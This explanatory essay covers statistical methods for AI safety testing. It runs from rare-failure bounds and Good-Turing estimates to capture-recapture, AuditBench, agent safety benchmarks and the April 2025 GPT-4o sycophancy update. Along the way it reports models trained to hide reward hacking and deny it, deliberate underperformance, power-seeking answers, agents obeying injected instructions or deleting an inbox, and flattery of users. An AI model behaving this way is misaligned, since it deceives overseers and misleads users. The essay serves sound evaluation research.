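Developers and regulators often want to establish that a model cannot do something, such as help with a particular step in making a weapon. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester first chooses a threshold p₀, the success rate at which the capability would be a concern, and starts from the hypothesis that the model succeeds at least that often. The tester may conclude that the model's success rate is below p₀ only if the results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis.

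The 3/n bound also applies when the model never succeeds. If a model fails all 200 attempts, the tester can claim a success rate below about 1.5%. To claim a rate below one in a thousand, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

A test also has to give a harmless model a fair chance of passing, and statisticians call that chance the test's power. If the threshold is a 1% success rate, a tester who sees no successes in 299 attempts can reject a true rate that high with 95% confidence. But a model whose true success rate is only 0.1% has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts and so failing the test. Allowing up to two successes requires 628 attempts, more than twice as many, to keep the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold below 5%. The harmless model then passes 97% of the time.

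Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of attempts needed by using a sequential test. The tester reviews the evidence after every attempt and stops once it is strong enough. In the example, the tester keeps a score that starts at zero. A failed attempt is slightly more likely at a success rate of 0.1% than at 1%, so it adds ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009. A successful attempt is ten times less likely at 0.1% than at 1%, so it subtracts ln 10, or about 2.3. The tester declares the rate below the threshold if the score reaches 2.94, and gives up on that claim if the score falls to −2.94.

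A model that never succeeds reaches the upper limit after 326 attempts, and one success delays this to about 580. For a model with a true rate of 0.1%, the test takes roughly 400 attempts on average, over a third fewer than 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. The tester has to fix the two limits in advance. A tester who stopped an ordinary fixed-length test whenever the results looked good would lose the 5% guarantee.

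*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) calls for sequential testing in model evaluation generally. It points out that ranking models, choosing between them and checking one during development need different amounts of data, but a fixed-size benchmark supplies the same amount for all three.

Testing many capabilities also raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a developer tests for 20 independent capabilities, allows a 5% risk of error on each, and the model is at the threshold on all of them, that chance is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each capability. The bound for a clean run then rises from 3/n to 6/n, so the developer needs twice as many attempts per capability for the same bound. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide the Simes correction, which uses the strength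 of all the results together and is usually less demanding.

When they applied these tools to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative results were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the testers had not run enough trials to support claims that strong. More trials would fix this weakness, but would not help if the testers' prompts and tools failed to bring out what the model could do.

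### Forecasting failures from near misses

The 3/n bound counts each test as a pass or a failure and doesn't account for how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method, developed mostly at Anthropic, that uses this information. It forecasts how dangerous the worst of tens of thousands of queries will be from a few hundred, and can do so even when the model gave no bad answer in the test.

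The method begins with the *elicitation probability* of each query, the chance that the model's response to it will show a specified behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 200 will usually look safe to a tester who tries it once. The tester can estimate the probability by sampling many responses. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can calculate the probability directly from those the model assigns to each successive piece of the sentence.

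Next, the tester converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. The tester fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high, and then extends the line to rarer queries. For a forecast about 90,000 queries, the tester reads off the score that only one query in 90,000 should exceed and converts it back into a probability.

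A simplified example with two points instead of ten shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. Written as powers of ten, these thresholds have exponents of −3 and −2, so the exponent shrinks by a third. A straight line in ψ means the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.05. The worst of 100,000 should have one of about 0.13, which means that sending that query would produce the unwanted answer about one time in eight.

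The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that ψ belongs to the Gumbel family, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. They offer an intuitive argument for that choice and check the forecasts against data.

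For the main check, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which are the versions before training as assistants. From random test subsets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 randomly chosen queries.

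The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the test had 900 queries and the deployment had 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

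The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but they would still matter to a developer who wanted to know whether a bad answer would turn up once a day or once a decade.

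Jones and colleagues also tested the method on less artificial measures. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole responses and checked them for a key term from the dangerous instructions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would produce the term in more than half of the responses to it. With a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, rising to 14 when no prompt in the test had made such an answer more likely than not. All of these are Anthropic models from 2024, and the tails for current models may have a different shape.

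If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of drawing out a harmful answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A developer who looks only for a single reliable way to misuse the model would miss this risk.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, for example when attackers change their approach after seeing what the model refuses. Their largest simulated deployment for the worst-query forecasts had 90,000 queries, which the email assistant would handle in only about two hours. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly would be too expensive.

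The forecast gets more information from each query than the 3/n bound does, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail. The tester also has to specify the behaviour before measuring its probability. The firm's staff could use the method to forecast how often the assistant will make forbidden promises, but they could not have used it to forecast how often the assistant ignores questions in long threads until somebody had noticed the problem.

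## Estimating the kinds of failure not yet found

How often testers have found each type of failure gives some information about the types they have missed. If nearly every type turned up many times, there are probably few common types left to find. If many types turned up only once, there are probably others about as rare that happened not to turn up.

Suppose the email firm extends its assistant to returns, complaints and changes of address, which gives it many more ways to fail. The staff draw 2,000 conversations at random from the new mail, read every reply and find 30 types of failure. Twelve types appear once, eight appear twice, and the other ten appear more often.

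### Types that appear only once

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next conversation will show a type of failure the staff have not seen. It is the number of types seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of conversations, n:

f₁ / n = 12 / 2,000 = 0.6%

At one million conversations a day, that would mean about 6,000 a day with an unfamiliar type of failure.

The staff can see why this works by setting aside each of the 2,000 conversations in turn and asking whether its failure would be new to somebody who had read only the other 1,999. If each conversation shows at most one type of failure, the answer is yes for exactly 12 of them. The next conversation comes from the same mail, so its chance of showing a new type should be about 12 in 2,000. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018) recount in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* that I. J. Good and Alan Turing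 worked on a similar problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers.

The guarantee that comes with the estimate is much weaker than the estimate itself. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use Good-Turing to study how often language models invent facts, and they set out a bound on its error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/δ)/n)

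of the true chance. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and with 2,000 conversations the bound comes to about 11 percentage points. The staff can therefore guarantee only that the true figure is below about 12%. To bring the bound down to one percentage point, they would have to read about 257,000 conversations.

The bound is so wide because it has to hold for every possible distribution of types. The estimate is usually much more accurate than the bound suggests. If the staff repeated the exercise with new mail, the count of 12 would typically vary by three or four, which would change the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points. The firm can reasonably use 0.6% for planning, but it shouldn't present the figure to a regulator as a proven limit.

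*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a different upper bound, which stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. In one of its experiments, the new bound held more than 95% of the time, as intended, while two bounds based on Good-Turing held every time. That suggests the Good-Turing bounds were looser than necessary.

Like the 3/n bound, Good-Turing assumes independent draws from the distribution that matters. Its estimate also depends on how the staff sort failures into types. Suppose their 30 types cover 90 separate failures. If they counted every failure as its own type because no two replies had the same wording, the estimate would be 90/2,000, or 4.5%. If they put all 90 under a few broad headings, each used at least twice, the estimate would be zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows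 the same effect in real data. When its procedure clustered items of text finely, nearly every item formed its own cluster and the estimated chance of something new stayed close to 100%.

The staff should therefore decide how to group failures before counting. Grouping them by remedy suits a developer who wants to know how many repairs remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* uses a similar criterion, with a language model as the judge.

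One conversation can also reveal several new types of failure at once. A long, angry complaint might account for five of the 12 types seen once, although it is only one of 2,000 conversations. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) corrects for this by counting the tests that contain at least one type seen once, instead of counting the types. If the 12 types came from eight conversations, the estimate falls to 8/2,000, or 0.4%. On eight real programs, the corrected estimate had a median error one fifth as large as that of the Good-Turing estimate.

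### Estimates in software testing

Security engineers often test software with a fuzzer, a tool that generates millions of inputs and detects crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, noticed that these engineers face the same problem as ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. Here, each test input is an individual, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code and whether the program crashes.

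Counting paths makes Good-Turing useful even before a tester has found any failures. With no failures, there are no failure types seen once, so an estimate based on failure types alone would be zero, however short the test. But a fuzzer that has never caused a crash will still have seen some paths only once. The first input that causes a crash would count as a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a crash.

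Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in many web browsers. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours the chance was below one in a million, and there had been no crashes.

Ecologists also estimate how many species are missing altogether. The Chao1 formula puts the number at about

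f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. For the email firm, this gives 12²/(2 × 8), or nine unseen types and 39 in all.

This estimate can be unsteady, as it was for libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours, the formula implied about 6,370 paths in total, and after 24 hours about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the formula gave a total of 5,408. Compared with that last estimate, the first was nearly 1,000 too high and the second about 200 too low. Across six programs and a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found that the estimates became less biased and more precise as the number of inputs grew.

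Many fuzzers use what they have found to choose what to try next, so their inputs are not independent draws. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in this case. An engineer who relied on them to decide when to stop might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level she thought she had reached.

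People who test AI systems follow leads too, often trying a few variations of an odd failure to understand it. Once they have reproduced each of the 12 rare types, no type has a count of one, so the Good-Turing estimate drops to zero even though they have not searched any new areas. They can avoid this by leaving follow-up tests out of the count.

Even a rough estimate can help the firm decide where to look next. Bubeck and colleagues studied how a tester with several sources of test cases can find as many dangerous ones as possible. Their original problem was an electricity grid with too many possible faults to simulate in the time available. Their method calculates the Good-Turing estimate for each source, adds a bonus for sources the tester has used little, and draws the next case from the source with the highest total. Suppose 200 attempts by hired attackers had produced eight types of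 failure that were each seen only once across all sources. The estimate for that source would be 4%, against 0.6% for ordinary mail. The firm should then probably pay for more attacks before it reads more mail, at least if it cares equally about both kinds of failure.

### Comparing two teams

An ecologist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with types of failure. Suppose the firm hires outsiders to test the assistant separately, and they find 24 types, 12 of which are among the staff's 30. The outsiders have found 40% of the staff's types. If they have also found 40% of all types, the total is

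30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The two teams have found 42 different types between them, which leaves an estimated 18 that nobody has seen. The Chao1 estimate of 39 was evidently too low, since the teams have found more than that.

The calculation assumes that the outsiders are no more likely to find a type of failure the staff found than one the staff missed. In practice they usually are, because both teams tend to find a fault that affects one conversation in 50 and miss one that affects one in 50,000.

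The two teams may also search in the same places. Suppose there are 60 types, but 24 of them occur only in long threads or in languages other than English, and both teams test short English emails. The staff find 30 of the remaining 36 types and the outsiders find 24. If the teams work independently within that area, they should have about 20 types in common. The estimate is 30 × 24/20, or 36, which is the correct total for short English emails. Together the teams have found 34 types, so the firm would conclude that two remain unseen, when the real number is 26.

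| Types found by both teams | Types found in all | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34 | 36 | 2 |
| 12 | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| 6 | 48 | 120 | 72 |

Human testers seem to look for failures in the same places. *STAR* (2024), which proposes a more structured way to organise red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), points out that people left to explore freely tend to focus on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. Rewarding testers for finding easily identified harms and having too little variety among them can both strengthen this tendency. Adding more attacks costs money and doesn't guarantee wider coverage, because many attackers may exploit the same weakness.

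The estimate can also be too high. If the staff test refunds and the outsiders test complaints, the teams will have few types in common, however many remain to be found. The same error occurs if the teams describe one fault differently and nobody notices. The staff may record "ignores earlier messages" and the outsiders "gives incomplete answers", and the firm will count two types instead of one.

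A third team would let the firm check whether failure types found by one team are unusually likely to appear on another's list. But if all three teams avoid long threads, their lists can fit the assumption of independence perfectly and still omit every failure that requires a long thread.

### Planting faults

Testers can measure their catch rate more directly by looking for faults that someone already knows about. In error seeding, one group of engineers plants faults in a program and another group tests it without knowing what they are. If the testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, their catch rate is 75%. If they also find 30 natural faults, and they catch natural faults at the same rate, there are about 40 natural faults in all and about ten are still undiscovered. This is capture-recapture again, with the engineers who planted the faults as the first team.

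Mutation testing automates the planting of bugs. A tool makes small changes to a program, one at a time, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and runs the test suite on each altered version, or mutant. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. A surviving mutant may point to a gap in the tests, or its change may make no difference to what the program does, in which case no test could kill it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests treating each mutant as a species and using the ecologists' estimators to work out how many could be killed with enough testing.

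The email firm could do something similar by deleting one rule at a time from the assistant's page of instructions and rerunning the suite. If the staff delete the rule about passing serious complaints to a human and every test still passes, either no test depends on that rule or the model follows it without being told. Either finding would be useful, even without an estimate of the total number of faults.

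### Models trained to hide a flaw

Some of the flaws that worry AI developers, such as a hidden goal, can't be planted by adding or deleting a line of code, so researchers plant them by training. In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting weaknesses in how training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three of them found the objective.

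Three of the four teams succeeded, but so small a sample gives only a rough catch rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. All four teams were also looking for the same flaw. The game is hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again. In another 2025 study, black-box access was not enough for teams to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

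To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues used 56 models instead of one, and an AI investigator instead of human teams. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours to plant. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who claim to work at Anthropic.

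The researchers planted each behaviour either by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or by training the model on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which it had behaved that way. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again by two methods. One gave the model only examples of replies that revealed nothing. The other also penalised examples of confession, and it worked better. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession make 56 models.

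The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A second model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model with each set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examine the target's internals helped with some models, but none did as well as the best black-box tools.

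The training method made a large difference to the detection rate. Averaged over the tools, the investigator identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It identified 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 planted behaviours. If an auditor found ten natural flaws in a new model, the higher rate would imply about 20 flaws in total, and the lower rate would imply about 45.

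An overall catch rate also doesn't show which flaws a method catches. The investigator's overall success rate was similar with conversation alone (35.5%) and with a tool that gave it summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program (30.9%). But with conversation alone, it spotted excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts and undue deference to users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it spotted the excessive concern in 37 attempts and the undue deference in 41.

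Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations, while a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their investigator also had ten guesses and knew there was a planted behaviour to find, whereas an auditor of a new model doesn't know how many flaws there are or when to stop looking.

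But some natural flaws may be easier to find. A model that has picked up a habit of flattery by accident hasn't been trained to deny it, unlike the models in AuditBench. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also find more. The published rates could be too high or too low for natural flaws, and nobody can tell which without knowing what those flaws are.

A poor result with planted flaws is easier to interpret than a good one. If the firm's staff delete rules and the suite misses half the deletions, it will probably miss natural faults of the same kind, and the firm should improve it. If it catches all of them, the staff have learned that it detects missing instructions. But deleting instructions could not have produced a fault like the long-thread one, which lies in the software around the model.

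### Failures that nobody counts

Good-Turing, capture-recapture and planted faults can all miss a type of failure that the grader does not recognise. Suppose the assistant is slightly curt with customers who have foreign names. Each reply looks acceptable by itself, so a person reading replies one at a time never records a failure. The curtness is therefore not among the types seen once, and neither team lists it. The staff could train a version of the assistant with this flaw and discover that their grader misses it, but only if somebody had already thought of it.

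The estimates also apply only to the kinds of input that the testers sample. Böhme notes that the statistical claims about libjpeg-turbo hold only for inputs that the fuzzer could have produced by altering its starting files in the ways available to it. The firm's 0.6% likewise applies to ordinary mail, not to messages from attackers.

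## Designing a suite from a list of risks and situations

Designers of evaluation suites usually start from a list of the kinds of failure that worry them instead of a sample of real use. They cross that list with a second one, such as situations or measures, and write tests for each cell of the resulting grid. The grid shows which cells still have no tests.

The email firm's original suite had only the first list. The staff could have crossed its ten types of failure with five situations: a single short email, a long thread, a language other than English, an angry customer and a business customer. That makes 50 cells, and 1,000 conversations would put 20 in each. With 200 long threads, the suite would probably have caught the disclosure of another customer's data. It would still have missed the ignored questions, which were not on the grader's list.

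### Scenarios and measures

Early suites for language models mostly collected existing datasets and scored models for accuracy on each one. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first listed what testers could measure and then chose from the list. The rows of their main grid are 16 scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language. The columns are seven kinds of measure: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They filled 98 of the 112 cells.

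The extra columns showed weaknesses that the accuracy scores alone did not. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, answered 72.6% of one set of questions about stories correctly, the third-best result. When the testers altered the text, for example by adding typing errors, its accuracy fell to 38.9%.

Liang and colleagues also measured how patchy earlier testing had been. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the 16 scenarios, and some prominent models had no test in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0% for its 30 models. This made models easier to compare, but both percentages are shares of a list that the researchers wrote themselves, with every scenario in English. If somebody added 16 scenarios in other languages and tested no model on them, the 96% would fall to 48%.

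The researchers acknowledged that nobody can consider every scenario or measure, and wrote that a broad evaluation should therefore name the major ones it leaves out.

The result in a cell may also depend on something the rows and columns don't cover. In HELM, one model's accuracy on one scenario ranged from about 30% to 80% depending on the details of the prompt, so two testers could have filled the same cell with very different numbers.

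### A shared list of hazards

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a ready-made benchmark that companies can use to compare the safety of chatbots. MLCommons, an industry nonprofit, built it around 12 hazard categories, from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation and specialised advice, and two types of user. "Naive" users ask for something harmful outright, while "knowledgeable" users add a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be safety researchers. Suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts, divided evenly among the hazards. MLCommons gives half to developers for practice and keeps the other half confidential so that nobody can train a model on the official test prompts.

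A group of language models grades the replies. MLCommons tuned it to let few unsafe replies through, so it also flags many safe ones. For the top grade, "Excellent", at most 0.1% of replies may be unsafe, which allows one unsafe reply in 1,000 within a single hazard. Even with a perfect grader and new prompts from the same pool, one unsafe reply in a random sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.47%.

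The benchmark covers only single questions and answers, so it can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation. Ghosh and colleagues also list hazards and users that it omits, including bias, inaccurate medical advice and expert attackers. Omitting expert attackers could matter a great deal. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its attack prompts to the model under test, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

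Because these gaps are written down, people can work on them. By late 2025, MLCommons had published grades for systems in French as well as English, was developing Chinese and Hindi versions, and had drafted a benchmark for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

### Testing pairs instead of every combination

A grid grows quickly as designers add lists to it. If the firm's staff describe each conversation by ten factors with four values each, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

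Combinatorial testing sets a more modest goal. The suite must include every *pair* of values at least once, for example French with a long thread, or an angry customer with a late parcel. A small case shows why this takes so few tests. With two languages, two lengths and two moods there are eight combinations, but these four conversations contain every pair:

| Language | Thread | Mood |
|---|---|---|
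| English | short | calm |
| English | long | angry |
| French | short | angry |
| French | long | calm |

Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors. If each factor has four values, each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in all. One conversation has a value for every factor, so it covers 45 of the 720. A suite that covers them all therefore needs at least 16 conversations, and programs that search for a good selection usually find one with a few dozen.

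A suite that covers every pair of values will trigger any fault that appears whenever one or two particular values are present, but it may miss a fault that needs three. In the small example, no conversation is French, long and angry. With ten factors there are 7,680 triples of values, and 30 conversations can contain at most 3,600 of them. Covering every triple takes at least 64 conversations, and usually more.

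The number of factors involved in a typical fault depends on the system, and can't be determined from the count of covered pairs. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined reports of past failures in conventional software. One or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures, and none needed more than six. An engineer working on similar software can use this record to justify testing pairs, or to decide to test larger combinations.

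The method suits language models less well, because a model may fail on a combination only some of the time, whereas a conventional program usually fails every time. In a suite of 30 conversations, each pair appears about twice on average. If the assistant goes wrong in 10% of conversations that combine French with a long thread, there is only a 19% chance that two such conversations will reveal the problem. Running each test many times would help, but the staff would still be assuming that the assistant treats all conversations of one kind alike.

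The staff also have to choose the factors. If they forget thread length, every test conversation could be a single email and the report would still show 720 of 720 pairs covered.

### Counting neurons

A list of a network's own parts doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. Testers of conventional software often count how many lines of code their tests have run. That count helps little with a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit of calculation in the network, and it counts as covered once a test has pushed its output above a chosen threshold. If the tests have done this for 600 of 1,000 neurons, neuron coverage is 60%.

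DeepXplore took several networks trained for the same task and altered inputs until the networks disagreed and inactive neurons became active. The disagreements gave testers a way to grade the outputs, because if one network steers a car left and another steers it right on the same road, there is good reason to suspect that one of them is wrong. DeepXplore found thousands of errors this way in networks that recognised images, steered cars and detected malicious software.

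The search for disagreement might have found the errors by itself, so this success doesn't show that neuron coverage tracks defects. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) examined the measure more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* When they generated tests to raise coverage, the suites found fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural, and produced a less even spread of answers from the networks.

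One reason the measure is weak may be that two tests can reach 100% coverage, if one activates half the neurons and the other activates the rest. The network's answer depends on the pattern of active neurons, and 1,000 neurons that are each either active or inactive have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. The experiments used networks much smaller than today's language models, so a better internal measure may yet exist. Its designers would have to show that it rises when a suite finds more of the failures people care about.

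### Forty benchmarks for agents

Most designers therefore still work from lists written by people. Such a list can look nearly complete while large gaps remain, as the testing of AI agents shows. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 and recorded which of ten categories of risk each one was designed to test. Some benchmarks have more than one main target, so the counts below add up to more than 40.

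| Risk | Benchmarks with this as a main target |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a user's harmful request | 4 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 5 |
| Using tools wrongly | 5 |
| Breaking rules or gaming a goal | 4 |
| Harm that arises between several agents | 9 |
| Corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| Damage to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
| Escaping human control | 6 |
| Exposing private data | 6 |
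| Unreliable or inconsistent behaviour | 0 |

Only the last row has no benchmark mainly about it, though seven touch on it in passing. This is a serious omission, because that row covers whether an agent that behaves safely will still do so when somebody rewords the request.

The filled rows are narrower than one would expect from their counts. All nine benchmarks for groups of agents run in sandboxes, isolated test settings that can't affect the outside world, and give the agents a limited set of tools. Six of the nine don't measure whether the agents remain useful. Across the whole survey, 24 of the 40 benchmarks don't measure this, and an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score on many of them.

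Six of the seven benchmarks in the memory row deal only with memory, and all six test attacks, such as planting false information where the agent will later look it up. None of the seven tests what happens when an agent's working memory fills up and its software replaces the history with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues link this problem to a case in February 2026, when an agent deleted the contents of an inbox after its user had given it that instruction.

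The survey also finds that more realistic settings reveal more unsafe behaviour. In a benchmark that used real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the vulnerable tasks. In an earlier benchmark, where a language model imitated the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. The two benchmarks used different tasks and models, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone, but it gives designers a reason to run the same tasks in both settings. Only five of the 40 benchmarks use real tools on an isolated computer or live websites.

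One researcher assigned the benchmarks to risks, and three language models then flagged entries to recheck. No second person coded the benchmarks independently, so another team might get somewhat different counts.

### Whether the benchmarks agree

Li and colleagues then ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys instructions that an outsider has hidden in its data. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table gives the unsafe scores for five of the models, where a higher score is worse.

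| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings agree, and it is 1 when they are identical. Li and colleagues calculated a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, below the average of about 0.25 for four random rankings. They concluded that the choice of benchmark can reverse which model is judged safer.

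Benchmarks for different risks can disagree without being faulty. A model may refuse harmful requests and still be easy for an outsider to trick, and a developer would want to know both. Because of such disagreement, a good result in one row of a grid is poor evidence about another row. The overall figure is also less informative than it looks, because ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them.

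The conflict between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to explain, because both benchmarks belong in the same row. According to these results, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the hidden instructions in every AgentDojo test and in none of the InjecAgent tests. The attacks may differ enough to cause this. Li and colleagues argue that the scores of 100% reflect real vulnerability, since the models ranked in a similar order in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces. But a scoring mistake that affected every workplace in the same way would also produce similar rankings. The finding that the benchmarks' rankings conflict depends heavily on the AgentDojo scores. If those scores were recorded backwards, Grok 4.20 would be the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. Somebody should read the transcripts before relying on this finding.

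### What a filled cell measures

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which can't be observed directly. "Safety" and "reasoning" can't be observed directly either. If two tests of the same quality rank people differently, at least one is probably measuring something else as well.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how 29 reviewers checked 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it claims to. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten papers had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence or argument for construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical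 tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models.

Some benchmarks reuse available material, which can change what they measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger ones. Other benchmarks require a skill they don't claim to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format, and a model that knows the answer but breaks the format may score the same as one that doesn't know it. Testers can tell these cases apart by testing the format alone and by reading the failed answers.

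AILuminate has a cell of this kind, although this is openly documented. In its specialised-advice category, which includes health, graders check whether a reply that gives medical advice includes a warning or a suggestion to see a professional, but not whether the advice is correct. A model could tell a patient to take a dangerous dose, add a disclaimer and pass in this category. A buyer who saw only a good grade for "specialised advice" could easily misunderstand it.

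The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. A benchmark may also be sound even if its paper doesn't argue that it is. Still, a designer who fills a cell with a published benchmark can't assume that its label is accurate, and often has to supply the missing evidence.

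### A missing row: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested the update. Staff ran fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, along with safety evaluations that mostly concerned malicious users but also covered subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

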